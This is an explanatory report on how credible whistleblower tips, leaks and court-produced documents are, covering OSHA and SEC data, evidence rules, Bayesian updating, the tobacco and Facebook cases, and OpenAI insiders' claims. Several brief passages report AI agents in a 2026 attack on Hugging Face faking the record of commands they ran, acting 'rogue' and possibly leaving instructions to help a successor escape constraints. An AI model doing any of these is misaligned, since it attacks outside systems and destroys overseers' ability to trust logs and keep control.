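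*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), a preliminary draft, uses more than a million tips sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. OSHA issued press releases about companies whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. The draft compares counties where a violation led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty fell below the cutoff.

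After a press release, tips about other workplaces in the same industry and county rose by about 15%, inspections by 14% and violations found by 21%. Heese and Leonelli calculate that 554 press releases led to about 460 extra tips, 205 extra inspections and 914 extra violations found over six months.

On these figures, there were about 45 extra inspections for every 100 extra tips, close to the usual 48 in the data. If the averages for inspections and violations cover the same visits, the extra inspections found about 4.5 violations each, compared with the usual three or so. The extra tips therefore seem to have been at least as useful as ordinary ones. Some may still have been wrong, since an inspector who comes to check a report of a missing guardrail may find a blocked fire exit instead. Publicity could also have made inspectors stricter.

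### Reports that stay inside the company

Many reports never reach a regulator. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analyzed nearly two million reports made through internal systems at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Their earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), compared companies that used these systems heavily with those that used them less.

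An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) in the use of internal reporting was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less paid in settlements the following year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. This pattern would be hard to explain if most internal reports were false accusations. But a well-run company might both encourage employees to speak up and avoid lawsuits for other reasons.

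Welch also argues in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* that secondhand reports are more credible than companies used to think. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells reporting systems and so has an interest in this conclusion.

The researchers saw no names or text from the reports, so they couldn't check the allegations and had to rely on how each company's managers had resolved them. A company might mark a report unsubstantiated because the accusation was false, witnesses wouldn't talk, an anonymous employee stopped answering questions, or the investigator didn't want to upset a senior executive.

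### Why counting successful tips misleads

Few whistleblower tips lead to government awards, which can make whistleblowers look almost always wrong. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025. It granted awards in 31 cases, according to *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), a press release from the law firm Phillips and Cohen. In another summary, the firm reports that 48 people shared more than $60 million, which works out to fewer than one recipient for every 500 tips.

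But an accurate tip earns nothing if the penalty is too small to qualify for an award, as Foot Locker's was. Other accurate tips may concern something the SEC already knows or considers too small to pursue. Most awards in any year are also for tips from earlier years.

The number of tips is also a poor measure of how many people report. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* notes that two people submitted about 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024, while everyone else submitted about 11,000. The SEC made awards to 47 people that year, or about one for every 530 tips. Excluding the two people's tips, the ratio is about one for every 230. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 staff to sort the tips and may miss some good ones.

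Figures on retaliation claims are even easier to misread, because they measure how often employees proved that their employer had punished them for reporting, not how often the original report was right. ACHR News' *Managing the Rise of Meritless Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*, an article written for employers, reports that OSHA found merit in only 45 of 2,787 cases, or about 2%. OSHA dismissed 1,665, and more than 1,000 ended with neither a merit finding nor a dismissal. Heese and Leonelli cite an older study of 677 retaliation complaints in which employees also won 2%.

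Imagine an agency that receives 1,000 reports, of which 600 are true. It has enough staff to investigate 300. It confirms 200 of those, finds that 50 are false and can't reach a conclusion on the other 50. Several accuracy rates would then be possible:

| How someone calculates accuracy | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmed reports as a share of all reports | 20% |
| Confirmed reports as a share of those investigated | 67% |
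| Confirmed reports as a share of those with a clear answer | 80% |
| Correct reports in a study of confirmed cases | 100% |
| The true rate | 60% |

More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the agency chose which reports to investigate. The agency would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of all the reports it received, including ones it would normally ignore. Even then, it would miss people who knew something but didn't report it.

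### Whether rewards bring out truth or opportunism

Much of the evidence on rewards comes from the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. It lets individuals sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

Critics say these awards tempt employees to bring weak cases or to skip internal channels that could have fixed the problem. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, proposes capping each award at $15 million. At a 30% share, an award would reach that cap only if the recovery was at least $50 million. The paper also proposes limiting awards to 10% for people who sue without first using their employer's reporting system. It estimates that the $15 million cap would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over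 25 years. Those cases all succeeded, so the estimate is not evidence about false reports.

The worry about weak tips has a better theoretical basis. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* uses a mathematical model to examine how good information can get lost among low-quality tips, and whether courts might sort tips better than an agency. The two people who sent the SEC 14,000 tips show how easily a few individuals can create that problem, whatever their motives.

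Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested the critics' argument most directly in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, using more than 5,000 suits filed under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals court decisions had increased what whistleblowers could gain in only some parts of the country, so the researchers could compare courts where the rules changed with courts where they didn't.

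Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits where potential rewards rose. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, which it would have little reason to do if the additional suits were obviously baseless. The share of suits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. Employees were no less likely to have reported the problem internally first, which is evidence against the Institute for Legal Reform's main complaint.

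This makes a flood of baseless suits unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that the quality of the claims improved. One of the court decisions gave whistleblowers more power to negotiate settlements, which could have increased settlements without making any claim more accurate. The government may also have joined more cases because there was more money to recover.

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and rewards are often available, but only 14% in other industries. They also found a lower share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare, but this is weaker evidence because shareholders' lawyers filed those suits, not the whistleblowers. Rewards may also deter fraud. According to Chicago Booth, Lee studied states that introduced similar reward laws and found that companies exposed to them had a lower predicted risk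 of accounting fraud and paid about 5% less in audit fees. The fraud prediction is based on warning signs such as overstated inventory, not on confirmed cases.

For many whistleblowers, a reward mainly makes up for what they lose. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers' annual income fell by up to $6,500 and that their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for about 21 years. The income estimates are rough because they are based on the neighborhoods where whistleblowers lived. The expected reward is an average of a few large payments and many cases that paid nothing, so many whistleblowers still lose money.

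Beri and Baker argue that the rate at which false reports lead to penalties matters, not the number of people who submit them. If honest companies expected fines anyway, they would have less reason to obey the law. An agency with enough staff to screen tips well can tolerate many bad ones. On balance, the evidence favors paying for reports of fraud, though experiments have produced conflicting results on whether payment weakens people's moral motives.

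### What carries over to AI

Fear probably also suppresses accurate reports at AI developers, where employees often have more to lose. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, roughly 14 times the expected reward under the False Claims Act. Beri and Baker therefore suggest that AI whistleblowers might need a larger share of any penalty than the SEC pays.

Opportunism is less of a worry with AI for now, because an employee can't earn a government reward for reporting a danger that involves no lawbreaking, though they may want attention or dislike their boss. Honest mistakes are a bigger concern, and most of this research doesn't separate them from lies.

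A more serious difference is that many of the most important claims about AI have no agreed standard to check them against. Officials can check a report of fraud against bank records and a legal definition, and an OSHA inspector can see whether a machine has a guard.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish between whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. An allegation that a company skipped a promised test is about compliance. It resembles the reports in the research on fraud and workplace safety, and an investigator with access to the test records could usually settle it. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking a framework into specific controls and checking each one, which would make vague promises easier to test.

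A claim that a company released a model too early is usually a judgment that the remaining risk was unacceptable, and two careful engineers could disagree about that after seeing the same test results. The outcome may not settle the disagreement either. If a release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, no disaster will follow 19 times out of 20, and the engineer who objected will then look mistaken even if they estimated the risk correctly.

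## Testimony, leaked papers and court-produced documents compared as evidence

Good evidence can usually settle whether a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. That evidence can come from an insider's testimony, leaked company records, or records a court orders the company to produce. Each is strong on some of the five questions from the opening section and weak on others.

| Question | Insider testimony | Leaked documents | Court-produced documents |
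|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone compel it? | Yes, with a subpoena; otherwise the insider decides | No | Yes, once a case reaches discovery |
| Is it complete? | Covers what one person saw and remembers | Covers what the leaker could reach and chose to pass on | Broad on the issues in dispute, minus privileged and deleted records |
| Is it authentic? | Clear if the insider is named | Someone has to verify it | Seldom in doubt, because the company supplied it |
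| Can lawyers cross-examine anyone? | Yes, if the insider testifies under oath | Only if the author or leaker testifies | Yes, they can question the people who wrote and received it |
| Does it come before the harm? | Often | Often | Rarely in a suit for damages |

### What a court lets a jury hear

Journalists and members of Congress can rely on whatever evidence they find convincing, but federal courts must follow the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), and state courts have similar rules. Most of these rules guard against a common way of being misled, so they are also useful to someone reading a news story about an AI company.

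*Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, generally requires enough evidence to support a finding that a witness has first-hand knowledge of the matter, though the witness's own testimony can be enough. An evaluation engineer could testify that she never ran a test that was part of her job, but not that the chief executive knew she hadn't run it, unless she had seen or heard something that showed this, such as a colleague telling him in a meeting. Expert witnesses are exempt, so a biologist who has never worked at the company could explain why the missing test mattered.

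Courts also restrict hearsay, which is a statement someone made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that it is true. The usual objection is that nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. A plaintiff suing the developer could probably use testimony such as "My manager told me we skipped the test," even though it sounds like hearsay.

Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts an opposing party's own statements from the definition of hearsay, including statements by its employees "on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while it existed." Teaching notes from Indiana University give the example of a maintenance man who empties a company's trash bins and says that he sees toxic waste going into the trash. He has no authority to speak for the company, but its opponents can still use what he said.

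How a court treats an AI whistleblower's statement can depend on whether she still worked for the company when she made it. If an engineer writes on the company's chat system that her team skipped a test, a plaintiff can offer the message as evidence against the company. If she posts the same sentence online a week after resigning, it is ordinary hearsay, and the plaintiff would normally need her to testify. The public mostly sees statements made after employees leave.

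The employee who made the statement doesn't need to have seen the event. According to the official comment on Tennessee's version of the rule (Tennessee Courts, *Rule 602*), a party's admissions don't require first-hand knowledge. A jury could therefore see a launch manager's message that nobody ran the test even if he was repeating what someone told him, although it might reasonably give the message less weight.

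A party that offers a document must authenticate it by giving the court enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. This standard is low. A leaker could describe where they copied a memo, or a lawyer could point to details that only someone inside the company would have known. If the leaker wants to stay anonymous, the lawyer can ask the company for its own copy in discovery.

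Records that a business makes routinely have their own exception to the hearsay rule. Under *Rule 803* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at about the time of the event, and the business must make and keep such records regularly. A witness or a certificate must establish these facts, and the judge can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. Indiana University's *Written Records Exceptions, FRE 803 (5) et seq* warns students that a document is not a "business record" just because a business made it.

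A plaintiff rarely needs the business-records exception to the hearsay rule to introduce a developer's own papers, because the rule on opposing parties' statements is easier to satisfy. The developer may need the exception, since it can't use the easier rule for its own statements. A routine test log would probably qualify, but an account that staff wrote after an incident, expecting a lawsuit, might not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement to his railroad about a fatal crossing accident as a routine business record.

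AI developers have an unusual problem with their logs, because AI systems can tamper with them. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR examined OpenAI's records of the July attack. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had at some point made it appear that they had run different commands from the ones they ran. METR said this was small-scale, but a lawyer could still use the finding to challenge the records.

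### Employees who take documents

A company can dismiss or sue an employee for taking documents, and courts don't automatically forgive the employee because the documents revealed something important.

Several courts weigh the circumstances in which an employee obtained and shared documents. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how the employee had obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained and why she handed them over. It also considered the employer's privacy policy and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. The court ruled against Kathy Niswander, who had given her own lawyers confidential insurance files unrelated to her claim of unequal pay, partly to jog her memory.

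New Jersey's highest court was more sympathetic to an employee in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive, copied more than 1,800 pages for a discrimination suit. The court thought her employer could have dismissed her for copying them, but it upheld a jury's verdict of retaliation because the company had no right to punish her for her lawyer's use of one of the documents in the case.

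How much material an employee takes can decide a whistleblower case. Mary Cafasso copied almost 11 gigabytes of files from General Dynamics before accusing it of defrauding the government. In 2011, the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a ruling that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The judges left open whether they would protect someone who took only what was reasonably necessary. But in 2017, a federal judge let Charles Erhart, an auditor at a San Diego bank, argue that whistleblower laws excused his taking of bank records, and a jury later awarded him $1.5 million.

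An AI engineer is therefore in a much stronger position if she gives her lawyer or the SEC a single test report than if she downloads the safety team's whole folder to a personal drive. She could also leave the report where it is and write down its title, date and location so that a regulator could demand it by name. But the company might delete the report first, which could be a crime if it meant to obstruct an investigation but would still leave her without the evidence.

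### Where each kind of evidence goes wrong

An engineer who testifies may know that her manager canceled a test, but not that another team ran it the next night. Her memory will also fade. She may be confident that a meeting took place before the launch when it was two days after, and that difference could decide a dispute about what the company knew.

Whistleblowers with grudges have a reason to exaggerate, but they are often right. Testimony that mixes fact and opinion in a single sentence can be harder to deal with. If an engineer says that management "recklessly cut testing to a week," investigators can check whether testing was cut to a week. They can't check "recklessly" in the same way, so it helps to ask how much of the accusation, if any, would remain without that word.

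A leaked document preserves what someone wrote at the time, but the leaker chooses which documents the public sees. Suppose a newspaper publishes an email in which a researcher objects to a launch. The email could be genuine, but the leaker may have left out, or never had access to, a reply in which the same researcher withdrew the objection after seeing new results. Readers should be more confident if the leak includes the whole conversation, or if the company has had a fair chance to supply anything missing.

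Discovery produces a fuller record than testimony or leaked papers, though it is limited to the pleaded issues, excludes privileged material and may be sealed. It also depends on what employees were willing to write down and what the company kept. In the US government's antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta criticized the company in 2024 for letting employees' chats disappear after 24 hours by default. Google had also trained staff to avoid certain legal buzzwords in writing, and employees copied lawyers on emails in ways that made the emails look privileged.

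AI developers' staff who expect lawsuits could easily form the same habits. They might settle an awkward question about a dangerous result by phone, then record the decision in a bland email. The company could hand over every document a court asked for and still reveal little. An insider who was on the call could explain what the email left out.

### How far one report should move a reader

An example with made-up numbers shows how to combine these kinds of evidence. Suppose developers skip a required test in 20% of their releases, and an engineer reports that her company skipped one. Assume the chance of such a report is 50% if the company skipped the test and 5% if it didn't, which makes the report ten times as likely if the accusation is true.

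Suppose that companies skip the test in 20 of 100 releases, and engineers report ten of those. Engineers also mistakenly report a skipped test in four of the other 80. Ten of the 14 reports are therefore true, so a report raises the probability that a company skipped the test from 20% to about 71%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by ten gives 2.5, and dividing 2.5 by 3.5 turns the odds back into a probability, 71%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability given new evidence.

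Suppose five engineers make the same report. If each found out separately, each report multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by ten. If all five are repeating what the same colleague told them, the last four reports add nothing. The table covers a case in between, where four people repeat the first report but check it slightly, so that each of their reports is 1.2 times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false.

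| Evidence | Odds that the company skipped the test | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Five people repeating one source | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| One report, and four people who checked it slightly | About 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| Five independent reports | 25,000 to 1 | Over 99.99% |

Readers shouldn't take the last figure too literally, because colleagues who share an office and read the same messages are never completely independent. But the difference is large enough that a reporter who writes that "five employees" confirmed something should say how each one knew.

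A company's denial usually does little to change the probability that an accusation is true. If a company would deny a true accusation 90% of the time and a false one 99% of the time, its denial lowers that probability only from 71% to 69%. A document can change it much more. Suppose a court obtains the complete test log and finds no entry for the required test. If a missing entry is 20 times more likely when nobody ran the test than when someone did, the odds that the test was skipped rise from 2.5 to 1 to 50 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

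The probability that an accusation is true also depends on how often releases skip a required test. If only 5% do, the same single report raises the probability to 34%, so the accusation is still more likely to be false than true. Nobody has good figures for AI developers, and the studies of whistleblowers in other industries don't provide them.

### Tobacco: 4,000 pages before 35 million

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in the 1950s. Discovery in *Cipollone v. Liggett*, a New Jersey case, produced some revealing documents in the 1980s, but the companies fought such suits so hard that few plaintiffs reached discovery.

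Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Starting in 1988, he helped sort the company's internal papers for its legal defense, and he secretly copied about 4,000 pages. They included a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

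The New York Times began reporting on the papers a few weeks later. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of them from an anonymous sender. The university put them online in 1995 after Brown & Williamson failed to get them back through the courts.

Williams would have made a poor witness because he had sought money from Brown & Williamson, and a lawyer suing the industry later helped him buy a house. But the papers were genuine, so readers didn't have to trust him.

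Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, provided evidence that the papers couldn't. The company had dismissed him in 1993, and he had signed a confidentiality agreement. In November 1995, he gave a deposition for Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry, with the company's lawyers present to object. He testified that the company's chief executive had privately acknowledged that nicotine was addictive, and that a company lawyer had edited the minutes of a scientific meeting to remove damaging material.

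Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, and its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier on his past. The Wall Street Journal checked the dossier and found little support for many of its most serious accusations. Wigand had testified from direct experience about specific events, so other witnesses and documents could confirm or contradict him whatever people thought of his character.

The mass document productions came last. Minnesota sued the industry in August 1994, three months after the Times published its first reports, and the case forced the companies to produce about 35 million pages, almost 9,000 for every page Williams had copied. In 1998, they also had to hand over roughly 39,000 documents that they had tried to withhold as privileged.

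Mississippi's attorney general was already preparing his lawsuit when the papers became public, so it would be too strong to say that Williams caused the state lawsuits. But the papers gave lawyers specific people, dates and research projects to ask about, which is valuable when the opponent has 35 million pages of documents.

### Facebook: Haugen's photographs before the state lawsuits

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), photographed thousands of pages of internal research and discussion on her screen before she left in May 2021. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, the SEC and Congress. The Journal published its first articles that September, and Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee in October.

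Facebook didn't deny that the documents were real, but disputed what they meant. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook published the slide with a note that the figure covered only girls who had already told researchers they had such issues. The correction was fair and greatly changed what the figure meant. Facebook would have had less reason to publish it if Haugen had not leaked the research.

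A Facebook spokesperson also objected during the hearing that Haugen had not worked on child safety and had no direct knowledge of it from her job. This mattered much less than it would have if she had claimed to have done the research, because she had brought documents written by the people who did it as part of their jobs. In a lawsuit against Facebook, their statements could have qualified as the company's own.

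In November 2021, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people. Two years later, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court. Their complaint drew on internal records beyond those Haugen had leaked. For example, the states alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram since early 2019 and had closed only a fraction of their accounts.

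In both the tobacco and Instagram cases, insiders gave the public a small and slightly skewed sample of the evidence, then officials with legal powers collected far more. But the states could sue tobacco companies over the cost of treating sick smokers, and could point to children already using Instagram. A state worried about a future AI catastrophe would have no comparable injury to show.

### Demands that don't need a plaintiff

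In 2026, regulators and members of Congress began asking for documents about AI safety incidents, which they can do without waiting for an injured person to sue.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. On October 14, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas an agency can issue before filing a case. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The details come from one unnamed source, who told Axios that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organizations and to make top executives testify.

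If a developer advertised a model as thoroughly tested while its own staff were reporting serious gaps, the FTC could compare the advertising with the staff reports and bring a case for deception. The agency's power over unfair practices covers some harms that involve no false statement, but it still focuses on consumers, so it would be harder to apply to a risky experiment with a model that no customer has used.

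Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on September 9 about the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he asked 16 questions and wanted answers by October 1. Hawley accused OpenAI of continuing the tests despite knowing that its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior."

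That accusation depends on dates that outsiders don't have. MeriTalk points out that METR's assessment did not determine when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. Three outside researchers had spent six days at the company, mainly studying the agents' activity from July 7 to July 13. According to Hawley, who also complained of redactions, they couldn't query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. A subpoena could obtain internal alerts and messages, which could show who knew what on which day.

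OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report," according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Representative Greg Casar didn't think the outside review was enough, and complained to Altman of "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. But OpenAI still controlled what the researchers could see, and METR said OpenAI also redacted some of the findings METR could share from a later pilot, according to Hindustan Times.

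Lawmakers who cannot compel answers tend to get incomplete ones. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI missed an August 24 deadline for internal incident logs and provided only some of them a week later. The Democrats were then in the minority, and Stanciuc explained that only Speaker Mike Johnson could get AI chief executives to testify under oath.

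Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* explains that from January 3, 2027, their committees will be able to compel executives to testify or hand over internal documents under threat of prosecution. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas Democrats will issue.

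It is uncertain how many of those subpoenas will concern AI safety. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to pursue, but AI safety has to compete with other subjects for attention. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of lawmakers' promises in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, and its latest entries in late November were about the chipmaker Nvidia and the return of its chief executive after a scandal. Some incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

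A subpoena doesn't guarantee documents either. If a company resists, the agency usually has to ask a judge to enforce it. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information to the attorney general. Less than seven weeks later, he accused the company of stonewalling. Alabama had a similar complaint in September, when *Katherine Robertson* (Knowles, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not provided everything the state's subpoena sought.

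Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, have also asked OpenAI for information, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Officials could start all of these inquiries into the Hugging Face attack without a whistleblower because OpenAI had disclosed its role. They would have had much less information to work from if the agents had never left the company's own computers.

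### When the company sends the subpoenas

Companies can also use discovery, including against their critics. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed two of the nonprofits that had criticized it, Encode and the Midas Project. Neither was a party to the case, although Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that a sheriff's deputy served Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, with a request from OpenAI for all his private communications about SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

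Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals. That is reasonable to investigate when a group supports the other side in court, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Johnston said he would happily have answered a simple question about whether Musk funded him. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

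Encode answered that it had no funding from Musk and would not hand over any documents. Calvin said he had heard nothing since. A lawyer can usually issue this kind of subpoena without a judge's approval, and if the recipient objects, the company has to decide whether to go to court to enforce it. OpenAI apparently didn't try to enforce this one, but Encode, which had three full-time employees, still had to find time and legal help to respond to a company worth about half a trillion dollars.

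Johnston's account should worry insiders most, because he said the contacts OpenAI wanted him to identify included former employees. An employee who tells a nonprofit about a skipped test may be relying on the nonprofit to keep their name secret, but a subpoena in an unrelated lawsuit could force the nonprofit to choose between protecting the employee and obeying a court.

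## OpenAI insiders' claims checked against later records

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit purpose, and the case, in which OpenAI subpoenaed its critics, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Former OpenAI executives, board members and safety staff testified under oath. Their testimony, along with admissions and documents that came out elsewhere, makes it possible to check some of what insiders had been saying for years.

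Two statements from 2024 contain many of the relevant claims. In August, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) urged Governor Newsom and the leaders of California's legislature to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI had lobbied against and Newsom later vetoed. The letter listed incidents that the two men thought gave the public no reason to trust the company. The next month, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" during his three years there.

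That phrase is a judgment, but both statements also contain checkable claims. Leaked contracts already supported the claim that OpenAI had threatened to take departing employees' vested equity. The other claims were harder to check.

### GPT-4 in India

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that GPT-4 had gone into use in India too early, in "direct violation" of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. Kokotajlo had raised the matter in The New York Times that June. He joined OpenAI in 2022, the year of the incident, but he presented the claim as something "some employees believed," so he had probably heard it from colleagues. Microsoft denied the claim.

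Senator Warren's office (2024) wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had tested the unreleased model in India, as part of a new version of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft withdrew its denial after Kokotajlo's account and questions from the press. Warren's staff took this from the Times, so their letter isn't a second source. Microsoft's reversal is much better evidence, because the company had no obvious reason to admit to a test that never happened.

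In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified under oath for Musk that the model was released in India before the safety board reviewed it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She added that the model posed no great risk. That makes the incident less alarming, but a company can't rely on a safety review that its partners can skip, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

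The central claim is therefore confirmed. OpenAI's share of the blame is less clear, because Microsoft ran the test and public evidence doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it beforehand. Warren's office wrote to OpenAI asking for "a detailed accounting" of every time its products had bypassed safety protocols. That accounting might have shown whether anyone there knew, but the letter had no legal force.

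### Weak security

Saunders testified that for long periods he or "hundreds of other engineers" could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. An engineer can know this first-hand, since he can see what his own account lets him reach. But Saunders didn't describe the weaknesses, date them, or say whether anyone had reported them. He had a good reason to leave out technical details at a public hearing, but giving dates would not have helped anyone steal the systems.

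In their letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo also mentioned a "major security breach." They linked to a Times report from July 2024, which said a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. In April 2023, executives told staff and the board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data.

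OpenAI didn't dispute that the breach happened, and said it had dealt with the problem and informed its board. So the breach is confirmed, although people can reasonably disagree about whether it was "major."

The breach doesn't prove Saunders's claim, because an outsider who reads employees' messages exploits a different weakness from an employee who copies a model's weights. To check the claim, an investigator would need to see the permissions engineers had at the time or the security team's reports about them. Neither is public, so the claim is unresolved.

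The letter also said that OpenAI had fired a colleague "in part for raising concerns about security practices." The colleague was Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the two men cited an article about his account of the dismissal. OpenAI told the Times that his concerns had not led to his departure, and the letter's claim is also unresolved.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" over four years. Safety researchers need a lot of compute, or processing power, to run experiments on large models.

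The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute." He would have seen both what the team asked for and what it got. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported a few days later that its computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Saunders told the Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed," but he gave no figure.

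OpenAI responded by interpreting the promise more broadly. Altman wrote in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company." The original announcement partly supports this reading, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the stated goal was to align superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI might count teaching ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, which it would have to do anyway to sell the product.

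The promise was also vague about timing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would have owed the effort 20 units over four years, or five a year if it spread them evenly. If the company's total had grown to 300 units a year later, those five units would be less than 2% of it. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the 20 units in the final year. A team that received 2% of the company's computing power in its first year might therefore have felt cheated even if OpenAI had not broken its literal promise.

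There is good evidence that the team ran short of computing power. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is unresolved, because that depends on what the promise meant and on usage records the company hasn't published. Reports of the Musk trial help little. Campbell described the loss of OpenAI's safety teams and said it would be difficult to achieve the company's mission "without that kind of work being done." But according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team. Saunders had already told the Senate in September 2024 that the team no longer existed. Either Campbell or the reporter seems to have mixed up the dates, a common error in testimony about events two years earlier.

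### GPT-4o's safety tests

In July 2024, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to finish testing the model for catastrophic risks before a launch date the company had already chosen. One anonymous employee said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team said that the tests had taken a single week, which was enough time, but that the schedule had been "squeezed." OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams.

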